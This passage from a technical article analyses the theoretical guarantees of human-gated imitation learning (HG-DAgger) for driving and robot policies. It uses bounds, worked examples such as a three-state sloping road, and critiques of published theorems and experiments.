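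When a person decides when to take over, the episodes without expert control are the ones that went well, so they are no longer a fair sample of the learner's own driving. The bound still holds because $d^0$ appears in both expressions and cancels, whatever its shape. This step therefore doesn't need a gate that ignores the state. The only advantage of a coin-flip gate here is that $p_i$ can be calculated from the schedule before anyone drives.

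The bound does not depend on when the first takeover happens. If the person first steps in at step 61, the states up to and including step 61 are the same in both versions of the episode, and only the last 39 can differ. One can therefore replace $p_i$ with the average share of the episode after the first takeover. In this example the share is 0.39.

The nearest published result is due to Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*. They study a teacher who guards a student during reinforcement learning, over an unlimited horizon in which later steps count for less by a discount factor $\lambda$. For any state-based gate they prove, in the notation used here,

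$$\lVert d_{\pi_i}-d_{\hat\pi_i}\rVert_1\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\left[g(s)\,\lVert\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)-\hat\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1\right].$$

The factor $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ acts as the horizon, and the expectation counts only takeover steps at which teacher and student differ. Suppose $\lambda=0.99$, a horizon of about 100 steps, and one episode in ten contains a takeover of 12 steps. If the two disagree at every takeover step, the right-hand side is about 2.4, which is useless because the distance between two distributions is never more than 2. The bound $2p_i$ is 0.2. If they disagree at only one step in each takeover, the two bounds are about equal. If many takeovers are false alarms, in which the teacher does what the student would have done, the bound of Xue and colleagues is tighter.

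They write that their analysis gives insight into all earlier intervention-based algorithms, including HG-DAgger. This is fair for the shift in states, but their theorem does not cover the loss in states without labels.

### The four-term inequality

With these pieces the main argument runs as in Theorem 4.1. As before, the loss lies between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{i}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\right]
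&\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\right]\\
&\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell^g_i(\hat\pi_i)+h_i+2\ell_{\max}p_i\right]\\
&=\epsilon^g_N+\gamma^g_N+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i.
\end{aligned}
$$

The factor 2 in the last term is unnecessary when the loss is nonnegative, and it appears here only to match Theorem 4.1.

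Take the 100-step drive again and suppose that every round looks the same. One episode in ten has a 12-step takeover, and the learner disagrees with the driver at one in twenty of the takeover steps and one in fifty of the steps where it drives itself. Let $\ell_{\max}=1$ and $u=10$, so that Theorem 2.2 multiplies each term by $uT=1{,}000$ to convert it into steps off the road.

| Term | Value | Extra cost, in steps | What determines it | Can the researchers measure it? |
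|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon^g_N+\gamma^g_N$ | 0.0006 | 0.6 | The training and the policy class | Yes, from the takeover labels |
| Mean of $h_i$ | 0.02 | 20 | The learner's actions where the person stays out | No |
| $2\ell_{\max}$ times the mean of $p_i$ | 0.2 | 200 | The learner and the person together | Yes, by counting episodes |

An episode has only 100 steps, so the guarantee gives no useful limit here. This is partly because the method overestimates the effect of takeovers. Without the person's help, the cost of an episode with a takeover can rise by at most 100 steps, so a direct comparison of costs would add 10 steps for takeovers instead of 200. The 20 steps for the unseen loss would remain, and filling in that row of the table would require knowing the driver's choices in every safe state.

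Training controls just the smallest entry. It is also the one the bound can do without. In the learner's unassisted driving, the episodes that would have had no takeover contribute at most $h_i$ to the loss, because the learner is in control at every step of them. All other episodes together contribute at most $\ell_{\max}p_i$. Hence, in every round,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\right]\le h_i+\ell_{\max}p_i,$$

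and this is tighter than the four-term inequality although the gated loss has vanished from it. The same trick does not work for DAgger, where $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ already includes the loss in states where the learner drives. Under human gating, copying the corrections well can improve the guarantee only indirectly, if it makes later takeovers rarer or brings the learner closer to the expert in the states without labels. Nothing in the proof connects a low gated loss to either.

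Researchers can set $\beta_i$ by a schedule, but the takeover probability $p_i$ is an outcome of running the policy. In each of three rounds for *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), researchers ran the best policy so far until 50 episodes had failed, and an annotator then marked the step at which each failure began. If every marked failure counts as a takeover, $p_i$ is the failure rate. A policy that fails half the time reaches 50 failures in about 100 episodes. One that fails a tenth of the time needs about 500, of which about 450 succeed and so provide no corrections.

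$p_i$ can at least be estimated. If a person watches 300 episodes and never takes over, $p_i$ is below 0.01 with 95% confidence. But $p_i$ may be small because the person rarely intervenes, even when the policy does badly. If the person never takes over at all, $p_i$ is zero and the unseen loss is the whole loss. At the other extreme, a person who never gives up control makes $p_i$ equal to 1 and the unseen loss zero, and the procedure is then behavioural cloning.

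### Why reweighting cannot recover the unseen loss

Statisticians have a standard remedy for data with missing labels, called inverse-probability weighting. Suppose that a visited state $s$ receives a label with a known probability $q(s)$. Let $z$ be 1 if the label arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and count each labelled state $1/q(s)$ times. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z}{q(s)}\,\ell(s,\pi)\right]=\frac{q(s)}{q(s)}\,\ell(s,\pi)=\ell(s,\pi),$$

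so the weighted average is correct in expectation. If the expert labels a random tenth of the safe states, each of those labels counts ten times.

The remedy requires $q(s)$ to be above zero in every state the car visits. If the person never takes over in a safe state, $q(s)$ is zero there and the weight $1/q(s)$ is undefined. If the person sometimes takes over in a safe state, $q(s)$ is positive but unknown. If it were one in a thousand, each label from that state would get a weight of 1,000, which would make the estimate very noisy.

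No statistical method can determine $h_i$ from the takeover data alone. Two drivers could take over at the same moments and steer identically whenever they are in control, but differ in how they would steer in the safe states, where neither ever drives. Training would then produce the same episodes and the same dataset with either driver. Yet the learner may agree with one driver in every safe state and with the other in none. Under a loss that counts disagreements, $h_i$ is then zero for the first driver and equals the whole share of unlabelled steps for the second. Spencer and colleagues make the general point in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a learner can become optimal everywhere only if one queries the expert everywhere.

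The two-driver argument assumes that the timing of a takeover carries no information beyond the labels. It may carry some if the person reacts to what the learner does. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), for example, shows that interventions can improve a policy even when they only flag undesirable states.

HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations supply some labels in safe states, but only on the expert's own path. If the learner, while it is in control, visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, then $h_i$ is at most $C$ times the learner's loss on the demonstrations. Cloning already works under this coverage condition, so human gating adds nothing to it. The condition can fail when a car drifts to the edge of its lane, where the driver may still judge it safe but the demonstrations have little coverage.

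One could recover the missing information by picking one step at random from each episode and, if the learner was in control there, asking the expert afterwards what they would have done. About 740 episodes would be enough to estimate $h_i$ for one round's learner to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Asking for a label is better than adding random takeovers, because a takeover chance of only 1% per step would raise $p_i$ to at least 0.63. But labelling afterwards, without control of the car, is the awkward task that human gating was meant to spare people.

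### Conflicting statements in print

Papers on human-gated imitation disagree on whether DAgger's guarantee carries over. Kelly and colleagues list theoretical guarantees among DAgger's attractions and credit some earlier variants with keeping strong guarantees while asking the expert for fewer labels, but they claim no guarantee for their own method, HG-DAgger. The earlier variants request labels when they predict a significant discrepancy between learner and expert. If the prediction is accurate, the two nearly agree on the unlabelled states, so the loss there is small by design. A gate that responds to danger does not ensure this, so HG-DAgger's paper is right not to claim the guarantee.

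In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) describe a system that predicts when a robot's policy is about to fail, stops it and asks a person for a correction. They write of intervention-based learning in general that "strictly speaking, this approach is not the same as DAgger", because the expert labels only the predicted failure states and the recovery from them. They correctly identify the assumption that fails but don't follow it through the proof. They also describe the approach as an attempt to use DAgger's convergence properties, but only the one about regret on takeover states still holds. They are also right to warn that nobody can guarantee how many corrections a person will have to give, since nothing in the theory forces $p_i$ down.

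Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *RLIF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from interventions. They grant that HG-DAgger changes the state distribution but add that "the essential idea of the method (and its regret bound) remain the same". They are right about regret in the online-learning sense, since $\gamma^g_N$ tends to zero just as $\gamma_N$ does. But a few lines earlier they use "regret" for the gap in performance, which they describe as quadratic in the horizon for cloning and linear for DAgger. The claim does not follow in that sense, because the linear bound needs a low loss on all the states that the learner reaches. Their own bound for DAgger is stated in terms of that loss, which takeover labels do not measure.

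## Can a learner copy every correction and still fail?

Yes, a learner can match the person at every takeover step and still get into the same trouble in every episode, if the mistake that causes it happens earlier, while the learner is in control. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proved a guarantee for training on takeover labels alone, but warned that it does not rule out this failure. Their counterexample is in the paper's supplement and in an appendix to the journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning*.

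### A guarantee about recoveries

The result is Corollary 2 of Spencer and colleagues, and they apply it to HG-DAgger by name. Let $d^I_{\pi}$ be the distribution of states that the person drives through after policy $\pi$ has left the region that the person considers good enough. If the training algorithm has no regret, some learner $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^I_{\hat\pi}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\right]\le\epsilon^I_N+\gamma^I_N,$$

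where $\epsilon^I_N$ and $\gamma^I_N$ are the hindsight loss and the average regret on takeover states. The proof is the first half of DAgger's. It needs no term for a shift in states, because both sides measure the loss during takeovers. The corollary therefore guarantees a learner that recovers much as the person would. Such a learner, they add, may still do "arbitrarily poorly when it comes to avoiding intervention in the first place".

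Their counterexample has six states, $s_0$ to $s_5$. The learner starts at $s_0$ and can choose between left and right only at $s_0$ and $s_1$. Going left at $s_0$ leads to $s_1$. The expert does not consider $s_1$ good enough because some of the moves have costs that the expert knows and the learner does not. Whenever the learner reaches $s_1$, the expert takes over and goes left. Spencer and colleagues charge a penalty of 1 for each bad state and 1 for each takeover action the learner gets wrong, which gives four cases.

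| Learner's choice at $s_0$ | Learner's choice at $s_1$ | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for wrong takeover actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

Human-gated training minimises only the last column, where three of the four policies tie at zero. One of them goes left at $s_0$ and needs the expert in every episode. Another would go right at both states, which is wrong at $s_1$, but it never gets there. Since the expert never acts at $s_0$, no amount of takeover data can break the tie.

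The example shows only that human gating *may* produce the bad policy, because the outcome depends on what the learner happens to do at $s_0$ before it has any labels. It also leaves out the initial demonstrations that Kelly and colleagues use to start HG-DAgger. An expert who wants to avoid $s_1$ goes right at $s_0$, so a single demonstration starting there would teach the learner to go right. Finally, the penalty for bad states is never more than 2, so justifying the word "arbitrarily" requires a different example.

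### Three states on a sloping road

The example below includes initial demonstrations and allows arbitrarily long episodes. It is elementary and does not come from a published paper.

A road slopes down from its middle, and a car on it can be in one of three states: Centre, Off-centre or Edge. Going straight leaves the car where it is at Centre or Edge, but lets it slide from Off-centre to Edge. Steering back moves the car one state closer to Centre, and has no effect at Centre. Each step at Edge carries a penalty of 1, and all other steps carry none. The expert goes straight at Centre and steers back in the other two states.

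The demonstrations start at Centre and stay there, so every label in them is "straight". The robot's episodes start Off-centre, perhaps because it has to pull out from the roadside. After cloning, the learner goes straight everywhere. Left alone for 100 steps, it would slide to Edge at step 2 and stay there through step 100.

Now a person supervises. They consider Off-centre safe, so they take over only at Edge, steer back to Off-centre and return control to the learner. The learner slides to Edge again at the next step. This happens 50 times in the episode, and all 50 labels record the same correction of steering back at Edge.

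The learner fits that label after one round, so its gated loss is zero from the second round on. Its average regret over $N$ rounds is $0.5/N$, all from the first round. Yet when it drives alone, it is at Edge on every even-numbered step, or 50 steps out of 100. Each further round adds 50 more copies of a label it already fits.

The task is easy because the policy class contains the expert and the recoverability constant $u$ is 1, since a single wrong action followed by expert driving adds only one step at Edge. The learner disagrees with the expert in half of the states it visits, so Theorem 2.2 bounds its extra cost by $uT\epsilon=1\times100\times0.5=50$, which is exactly the cost it incurs. In the four-term inequality, the terms that training controls vanish while the unseen loss stays at 0.5.

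With DAgger, the person would label Off-centre in the first round the robot drives. The next learner steers back at step 1 and stays at Centre for the rest of the episode. Human gating does just as well if the person takes over at Off-centre, before the slide. They then supply only the label the learner needs, one per episode instead of 50.

| Training data | Label at Off-centre | Label at Edge | Steps at Edge when the learner drives alone |
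|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | None | 99 |
| Demonstrations and takeovers at Edge | None | Steer back | 50 |
| Demonstrations and takeovers at Off-centre | Steer back | None | 0 |
| Demonstrations and DAgger's labels | Steer back | Steer back | 0 |

A longer recovery makes the failure worse. Suppose the slide carries the car to the bottom of a wide verge, where every step costs 1, and steering back up to Off-centre takes nine steps. The person drives all nine, so takeover labels now cover 90 of the 100 steps. The learner copies every one of them and spends 90 steps on the verge. With a recovery of $k$ steps, the total cost is $Tk/(k+1)$, which approaches the maximum of $T$ as $k$ grows. This justifies the word "arbitrarily".

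Success therefore depends on whether the gate ever fires in the causal state, where the learner makes the choice that causes the failure. According to the survey *Physical AI*, adding corrections to the data helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. In the sloping-road example, the corrections are accurate and cover the failure but not its cause.

Driving policies do get caught in loops of this kind. In the simulated driving study *CRRL* (2026), a recovery manoeuvre repositioned a stalled vehicle, and the policy then repeated the actions that had caused the stall. An automatic module, not a person, performed the recovery, so this is evidence that the loop occurs but doesn't indicate how often human gating produces it.

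### When the failure goes away

The person can break the loop by keeping control for longer. If they take over at Edge and drive all the way to Centre, they pass through Off-centre and label it. This works less reliably on a real road, because the car returns through the same position with a different heading, and the learner may treat that as a different state.

The learner avoids this failure if the initial demonstrations include the causal state. In the three-state problem, cloning alone would have succeeded if even one demonstration had started Off-centre. But starting the demonstrations and robot episodes in the same state is not enough. Suppose both start at Centre, and at each step there a gust of wind pushes the car Off-centre with probability 0.01. If the expert drove on a calm day, the learner that copies takeovers at Edge still spends about 18 of 100 steps at Edge, because it never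 returns to Centre after the first gust. Ten demonstrations on an equally windy day would contain about ten gusts, and the expert's response to any one of them would supply the missing label.

The loop generally requires something to take the learner off the expert's path, such as a different starting state, a disturbance missing from the demonstrations, or an inability to fit the demonstrations exactly. In the three-state example, Spencer and colleagues' coverage constant $C$ is infinite.

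A learner that generalises is harder to judge. Suppose it sees its distance from the middle of the road and has labels on either side of Off-centre, "straight" at Centre and "steer back" at Edge. Any rule that switches from "straight" to "steer back" somewhere between Centre and Edge fits the data perfectly, so the training loss is the same for rules that work and rules that don't. A learner that copies its nearest example will slide if Off-centre is closer to Centre, and recover if it is closer to Edge.

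Continuous steering makes failure less likely. If the labels are 0° at Centre and 10° at Edge, a straight-line fit gives 5° halfway, which may be enough to hold the car on the slope. Labels at neighbouring states don't help when the mistake is unrelated to them, for example when the learner misses a turning 30 metres before it ends up on the verge.

Generalising from recoveries can also make a learner drive less smoothly. Spencer and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn, starting every method from the same poor parameters and one full demonstration. HG-DAgger needed 223 expert samples to learn to avoid collisions, fewer than the 311 that their own method used, while cloning still had not learned to after 1,680. So the failure in their counterexample did not occur on their robot. But the car wove from side to side and drove nearly twice as jerkily as the human.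 They attribute this to the training data, which consisted largely of jerky recoveries, and their own method tries to correct it by also learning from the timing of takeovers.

### Where takeovers begin in practice

However, people sometimes take over before the car reaches the edge of the road. In the three-state example, the learner visits Off-centre 50 times in the first supervised episode. If the person takes over on 5% of those visits, the chance of getting at least one Off-centre label in that episode is about 92%, and one is enough for a learner that treats each state separately. The gate therefore has to fire in the causal state, but only sometimes. A neural network would probably need more than one such label, since thousands of "straight" labels from Centre would push its Off-centre prediction toward "straight" too.

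It is unclear how often real gates fire in causal states, but there are reasons to expect them to fire late. *ValueFormer* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, places the start of the trouble 1.5 seconds before the takeover, which would be seven or eight steps for a car that makes five decisions a second. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled. *Learning from Fleet Experience* filters out the start of each takeover, which removes the labels closest to the mistake.

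Researchers can also choose where corrections start themselves. For *FailPoint-X* (2026), an annotator marked the interval in which each failure may have begun, usually 10 to 40 frames long. The operator then started corrections from ten randomly chosen frames in that interval, with the robot restored to its state at each one. The operator's reaction time therefore doesn't affect where corrections start, but one person marked all the intervals, so nobody knows whether a second annotator would have chosen the same ones.

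Two experiments varied the timing of takeovers directly. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) simulated human gating with a rule that calls in the expert once a preset failure condition is met. In 12 of 15 simulated settings, the resulting policies did worse than policies trained on full demonstrations with the same number of expert actions. This result is expected if late takeovers miss the causal states and full demonstrations include them. However, the rule probably calls in the expert later than an attentive person would take over, and when a person did the gating on a real cable-insertion task, it beat cloning.

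In the same work, a later takeover sometimes worked better. Zhao and colleagues tried six fixed takeover times on a drawer task with a changed grasp, and success rose from 42% with immediate takeover to 78% with takeover at step 80. The expert finished every episode after taking over, so an immediate takeover used much of a fixed budget of expert actions on behaviour the policy had already mastered.

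In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset showing the robot's planned motion, so they could step in before an error. Both sides of the comparison used HG-DAgger's training method, with five correction episodes and 25 test runs per figure, and kept the original demonstrations in the training data.

| Task | Success after ordinary takeovers | Success after early takeovers | Success after a mixture |
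|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% |
| Cooking a carrot | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% |

Early takeovers alone gave no consistent gain, and with 25 runs, one run accounts for a four-point gap. If late gating were the main obstacle, early takeovers should have helped more. The demonstrations may already have covered many of the causal states. Jiang and colleagues report that early takeovers did reduce needless recovery motions in successful episodes by a factor of about ten.

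The mixture did best on all four tasks, although only its lead on the lemon task is clearly larger than chance would produce. The three-state example suggests why a mixture could help. A person who always steps in at Off-centre never labels Edge, and if a gust later pushes the car to Edge, the learner will go straight and stay there for the rest of the episode.

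## How good must the gating rule be for a bound to hold?

A gate supports a bound on the learner's own driving if it stops almost every costly action before the first takeover of an episode, and if it now hardly ever fires. The person in the three-state example failed on both counts, since they let the slide from Off-centre pass and then had to take over in every episode. With gate tolerance $\delta$, missed errors $M$ and takeover probability $p$, the bound is

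$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\delta T+uM+pT.$$

The derivation rearranges the argument behind Theorem 2.2 and does not come from a published paper.

### Following the learner to the first takeover

Let $A_t(s,a)$ be the extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and leaving the rest of the episode to the expert. The recoverability constant $u$ limits this extra cost, and the gate tolerance $\delta$ is a much lower threshold on it. A missed error is a learner action that the gate lets pass even though its extra cost exceeds $\delta$. $M$ is the expected number of missed errors per episode before the first takeover.

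Now imagine a relay. The learner drives until the person first takes over, and the expert then drives to the end of the episode without handing back. One can build the relay up step by step, as in the proof of Theorem 2.2. In hybrid $t$ the person supervises the learner for the first $t$ steps, and the expert drives from then on in any case. Hybrid 0 is the expert and hybrid $T$ is the relay. Hybrids $t-1$ and $t$ differ only in episodes where the person has not taken over by step $t$, and there the expected cost differs by $A_t$. Adding up the steps gives

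$$J_{\text{relay}}-J(\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\,<\,\text{first takeover}}A_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\delta T+uM,$$

because at most $T$ actions pass within the tolerance, at a cost of at most $\delta$ each, and every missed error costs at most $u$.

Removing the person can change only the episodes that had a takeover, as in the earlier comparison of state distributions. These episodes occur with probability $p$, and each can add at most $T$ to the total cost, so the expected cost rises by at most $pT$.

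The gate may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the action the learner is about to take, but not on future chance events, because $A_t$ averages over them. If the driver reacts to a pothole, the pothole has to be part of the state $s_t$. The expert who finishes the episode must also be the same $\pi^*$ used in the benchmark $J(\pi^*)$.

This argument doesn't use the surrogate loss or regret, so the bound holds for any fixed learner, however it was trained. Harmless disagreement also adds nothing to the bound. In the earlier analysis, the learner that weaves inside its lane, with an unseen loss of 0.6, had a term of $uT\times0.6=600$ steps. Here the weaving adds nothing if it never makes the car leave the road.

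For the 100-step drive with $u=10$, $\delta=0.01$ and $M=0.05$ (one missed costly action in every twenty episodes), the tolerance term is 1 step off the road and missed errors add 0.5. With $p=0.05$, takeovers add 5, so the learner's extra cost is at most 6.5 steps. With $p=0.2$, it is at most 21.5. If the first takeover tends to come halfway through the episode, only about half of the steps can differ, and the bound for $p=0.2$ falls to about 11.5.

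Ross and colleagues note that if the influence of earlier states fades exponentially at rate $r$ while the expert drives, $u$ is of order $1/(1-e^{-r})$. That expression is about 10 when $r=0.1$, so the example's value of $u=10$ implies that the effect of a mistake on the car shrinks by roughly a tenth at each step.

### Gates that fire too often or too rarely

This example compares four gates on the same frozen learner. In one episode out of twenty, the learner makes a serious error at a random step, and if nobody intervenes, it keeps making errors until the episode ends, about 50 in all. Each of its other actions adds a penalty of at most $\delta=0.01$.

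| Gate | $M$ | $p$ | $\delta T$ | $uM$ | $pT$ | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires just before the serious error | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Fires one step after it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Fires before it, and early in 11 of the other 19 episodes | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 61 |
| Never fires | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 26 |

The learner is the same in every row, and only the quality of the evidence changes. Its true extra cost is at most 3.5 steps per episode on average, with 1 from the small errors and 2.5 from the serious ones (50 steps in a twentieth of the episodes).

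A gate that intervenes too often inflates $p$. This fault is easy to spot by counting takeovers, although the count doesn't show whether the learner is bad or the person is nervous. A gate that intervenes too rarely inflates $M$, which nobody tracks. A team that saw no takeovers and assumed $M=0.05$ would compute a bound of 1.5 steps, less than half of what the true figure may be for this learner.

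Raising the tolerance by 0.01 loosens the bound as much as one more episode with a takeover per hundred. One more missed error counts for $u=10$ steps in the bound, while one more episode with a takeover counts for $T=100$. When the bound is used to judge a finished policy, it is therefore better for the person to let a few errors go. During training on a real road the opposite is better, because a missed error may wreck the car and a false alarm wastes a few seconds.

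People do not have a specific value of $\delta$ in mind, but the bound does not require one. It holds for every $\delta$, provided that $M$ counts the errors above that value, so an analyst can choose the value that makes the sum smallest.

### What a run without takeovers proves

If 300 episodes pass without a takeover, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is at most 0.01. At 20 seconds per drive, that is 100 minutes of watching. The bound for the car then falls to $1+0.5+1=2.5$ steps, if the assumed values of $\delta$ and $M$ are right. With one takeover during the test, the same confidence requires 473 episodes, and with two it requires 628.

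The learner must stay frozen throughout, because each retraining produces a different policy with a different $p$. Testing several learners also makes a false pass more likely. A learner with $p=0.01$ passes a 300-episode test by luck about one time in twenty, so if a team tests ten such learners, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team would have to watch each learner for about 530 episodes.

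Checking $M$ takes far more work. In a simulator, researchers could pick random steps, restore the state at each one, and compare letting the learner act once before the expert takes over with letting the expert drive from the start. Since $M=0.05$ means one missed error in 2,000 steps, they would have to audit about 6,000 steps without finding one. Each audit would need many runs to detect an extra cost as small as 0.01.

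If the cost is recorded, we can bound the learner's expected cost without $\delta$, $u$ and $M$. Suppose the 300 episodes contain no takeovers and no steps off the road. Then, with the same confidence, the probability that an episode contains either is at most 0.01, so the learner's expected cost is at most $0.01\times100=1$ step. The conditional bound is useful when nobody can measure the cost and we have to rely on the person's judgement instead, as may be the case in clothes folding.

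### Does imitating the takeovers make the gate go quiet?

Under the conditional bound, a run without takeovers is evidence about the policy that was run, but the bound does not show that training on takeovers will ever produce such a run. A team may train for a year without getting one. DAgger's theorem, by contrast, guarantees before training that a good policy will appear in the sequence.

There is one condition under which the regret result from the earlier analysis does supply the missing link. Suppose that every takeover begins at a step where the learner's proposed action differs from the expert's, and that the recorder keeps the label from that step. Each takeover then adds at least 1 to the loss summed over its episode, so the expected number of takeovers per episode is at most $T\ell^g_i(\hat\pi_i)$, and $p_i$ can't exceed that number. Averaging over the rounds gives

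$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\le T\left(\epsilon^g_N+\gamma^g_N\right).$$

If some policy in $\Pi$ fits the corrections, the right-hand side tends to zero, and so does the average takeover rate. This argument, too, is elementary and does not come from a published paper. In practice the gated loss must be very small, since getting $p$ down to 0.05 this way requires a loss of 0.0005. A small gated loss also does not reduce $M$, because errors that the gate lets pass never enter it.

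The condition is easy to break. The three-state example breaks it because the person kept taking over at Edge after the learner had learned the correction there. Discarding the first labels of each takeover, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* does, also breaks it.

A car can drive well under an expert's guard even when the learner controlling it cannot drive alone. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) showed this in simulation in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. They trained a learner by reinforcement learning, with an expert policy ready to take over, and gave the learner the reward that the guarded car earned. Without a limit on takeovers, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road, which made the expert take over extremely often. It completed none of its test drives alone. With a penalty that kept takeovers rare, the same method reached 85% success, against 86%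 for the expert. An HG-DAgger learner gains nothing from provoking takeovers, so this particular failure should not carry over to it.

### Published bounds on the assisted system

Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem about their gate. The learner's action goes through if the expert policy would have chosen it with probability at least $\eta$, and otherwise the expert acts. They assume that the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most $\kappa$ in every state. With discount factor $\lambda$, the expected discounted number of failures of the *assisted* car is at most

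$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}K_\eta\right),$$

where $K_\eta$ is the largest size that the set of permitted actions can have in any state. With finitely many actions, it is easy to see where $1/\eta$ comes from. The expert gives all unsafe actions together a probability of at most $\kappa$, and each action that passes has an expert probability of at least $\eta$, so the learner's chance of taking an unsafe action that passes is at most $\kappa/\eta$.

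For $\kappa=0.001$, $\lambda=0.99$, $\eta=0.05$ and $K_\eta=1$, the bound is 12 failures, compared with at most 0.1 for the expert alone. In the experiments, the guarded car had almost no failures. The bound does not depend on how good the learner is, so it applied equally to the learner that drove at the edge of the road. It limits failures only during training, while the guard is present.

Raising $\eta$ makes the theorem's bound smaller. It also makes the gate intervene more readily, until at $\eta=1$ the expert would collect all the data. But when the learner was tested on its own, its performance fell as $\eta$ rose above 0.05, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the learner having less freedom to explore.

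A gate based on cost comes closer to the conditional bound. In the work of Xue and colleagues, a teacher takes over when the learner's action would lower the expected return by more than a threshold, given that the teacher drives afterwards. That threshold is the gate tolerance $\delta$ under another name, and since this gate checks the quantity directly, it has no missed errors. Their Theorem 3.4 states that the assisted system's return falls short of the teacher's by at most

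$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the disagreement between teacher and learner that occurs at takeover steps. Without the factor $1-\beta$, and with $1/(1-\lambda)$ acting as the horizon, this is $\delta T$.

The factor itself is doubtful, because the paper's appendix restates the theorem without it and the proof step that introduces it does not follow from the definition of $\beta$. Suppose the learner differs greatly from the teacher at a few takeover steps and slightly at all the others, and each slight difference produces the full loss of $\delta$. Then $\beta$ is close to 1 and the published allowance is close to zero, while the true loss is close to $\delta/(1-\lambda)$. The correct factor is the discounted share of steps that the learner controls.

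For a gate that compares actions and not their consequences, the same paper has a weaker result, in which the allowance grows with $1/(1-\lambda)^2$. Such a gate treats a small difference in steering the same beside a ditch as on an open road, though it can matter far more beside the ditch. It also holds the learner back. In the paper's example, a learner tries to overtake a slow car that the cautious teacher would stay behind, and the gate blocks the overtaking every time, while a gate based on the return allows it.

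The experiments used a threshold of 1.2 with $\lambda=0.99$, so the theorem guarantees that the assisted car's discounted return is at most 120 units below the teacher's. The theorem also assumes exact values, but the experiments estimated them with an ensemble of ten networks. If an estimate of the cost difference can be off by $e$, the real tolerance is $\delta+e$.

### Published bounds on the learner alone

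An appendix theorem of Xue and colleagues does reach the learner by itself. Written for costs between 0 and 1, its central step is

$$J(\hat\pi_i)\le J(\pi_i)+\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\left[g(s)\,\lVert\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)-\hat\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1\right],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the assisted system. The expectation counts disagreement at takeover steps only, which takeover labels do measure. Adding the bound on the assisted system gives a guarantee for the learner alone that contains no unseen loss, provided that the gate really stops every action that costs more than $\delta$.

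The extra term in the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose that one episode in twenty contains a takeover and that the learner and teacher disagree at one step of it. With $\lambda=0.99$, the extra term is about 10, compared with 5 for $pT$. If they disagree at 12 steps of the takeover, the extra term is about 120, and $pT$ is still 5.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan use people's feedback to train a separate gating program, which calls the person when it predicts that the long-term result will be better under human control. People then rate whether each call was justified, and whether their latest stretch of driving was better than the one before. The learner receives a reward of $-1$ for the action just before each takeover and 0 otherwise, and does not copy the person at all.

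Their Theorem 3.1 guarantees that the assisted system's return is at least that of the better of the person and the learner, minus $2e_r/(1-\lambda)^2$, where $e_r$ is the largest error of the reward model fitted to the feedback. Theorem 3.2 guarantees that the learner alone falls short of the person's return by at most $4e_r/(1-\lambda)^2$.

The second theorem applies to the learner that is *optimal* under the takeover penalty, and its proof assumes that this learner no longer triggers the gate. It therefore relies on the same premise as a takeover-free run and doesn't explain how training reaches that point. If the gate never triggers, the assisted system is identical to the learner, so Theorem 3.1 already gives the result with 2 in place of 4, provided the gate's value function matches that learner. The printed proof also omits several minus signs, but restoring them gives the stated bound.

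The allowance of $4e_r/(1-\lambda)^2$ is again large. With $\lambda=0.99$, the setting used in the experiments, and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. The allowance is below 100 only if the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.0025. In the driving experiment with human participants, people were involved in about 40% of all training steps, so interventions were frequent over the run as a whole. Driving without human help, the learner then completed 40% of its test drives, compared with 19% for the next-best method.

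| Result | What the gate responds to | Assisted system | Learner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 1 | How likely the expert is to take the learner's action | Bounded | No bound |
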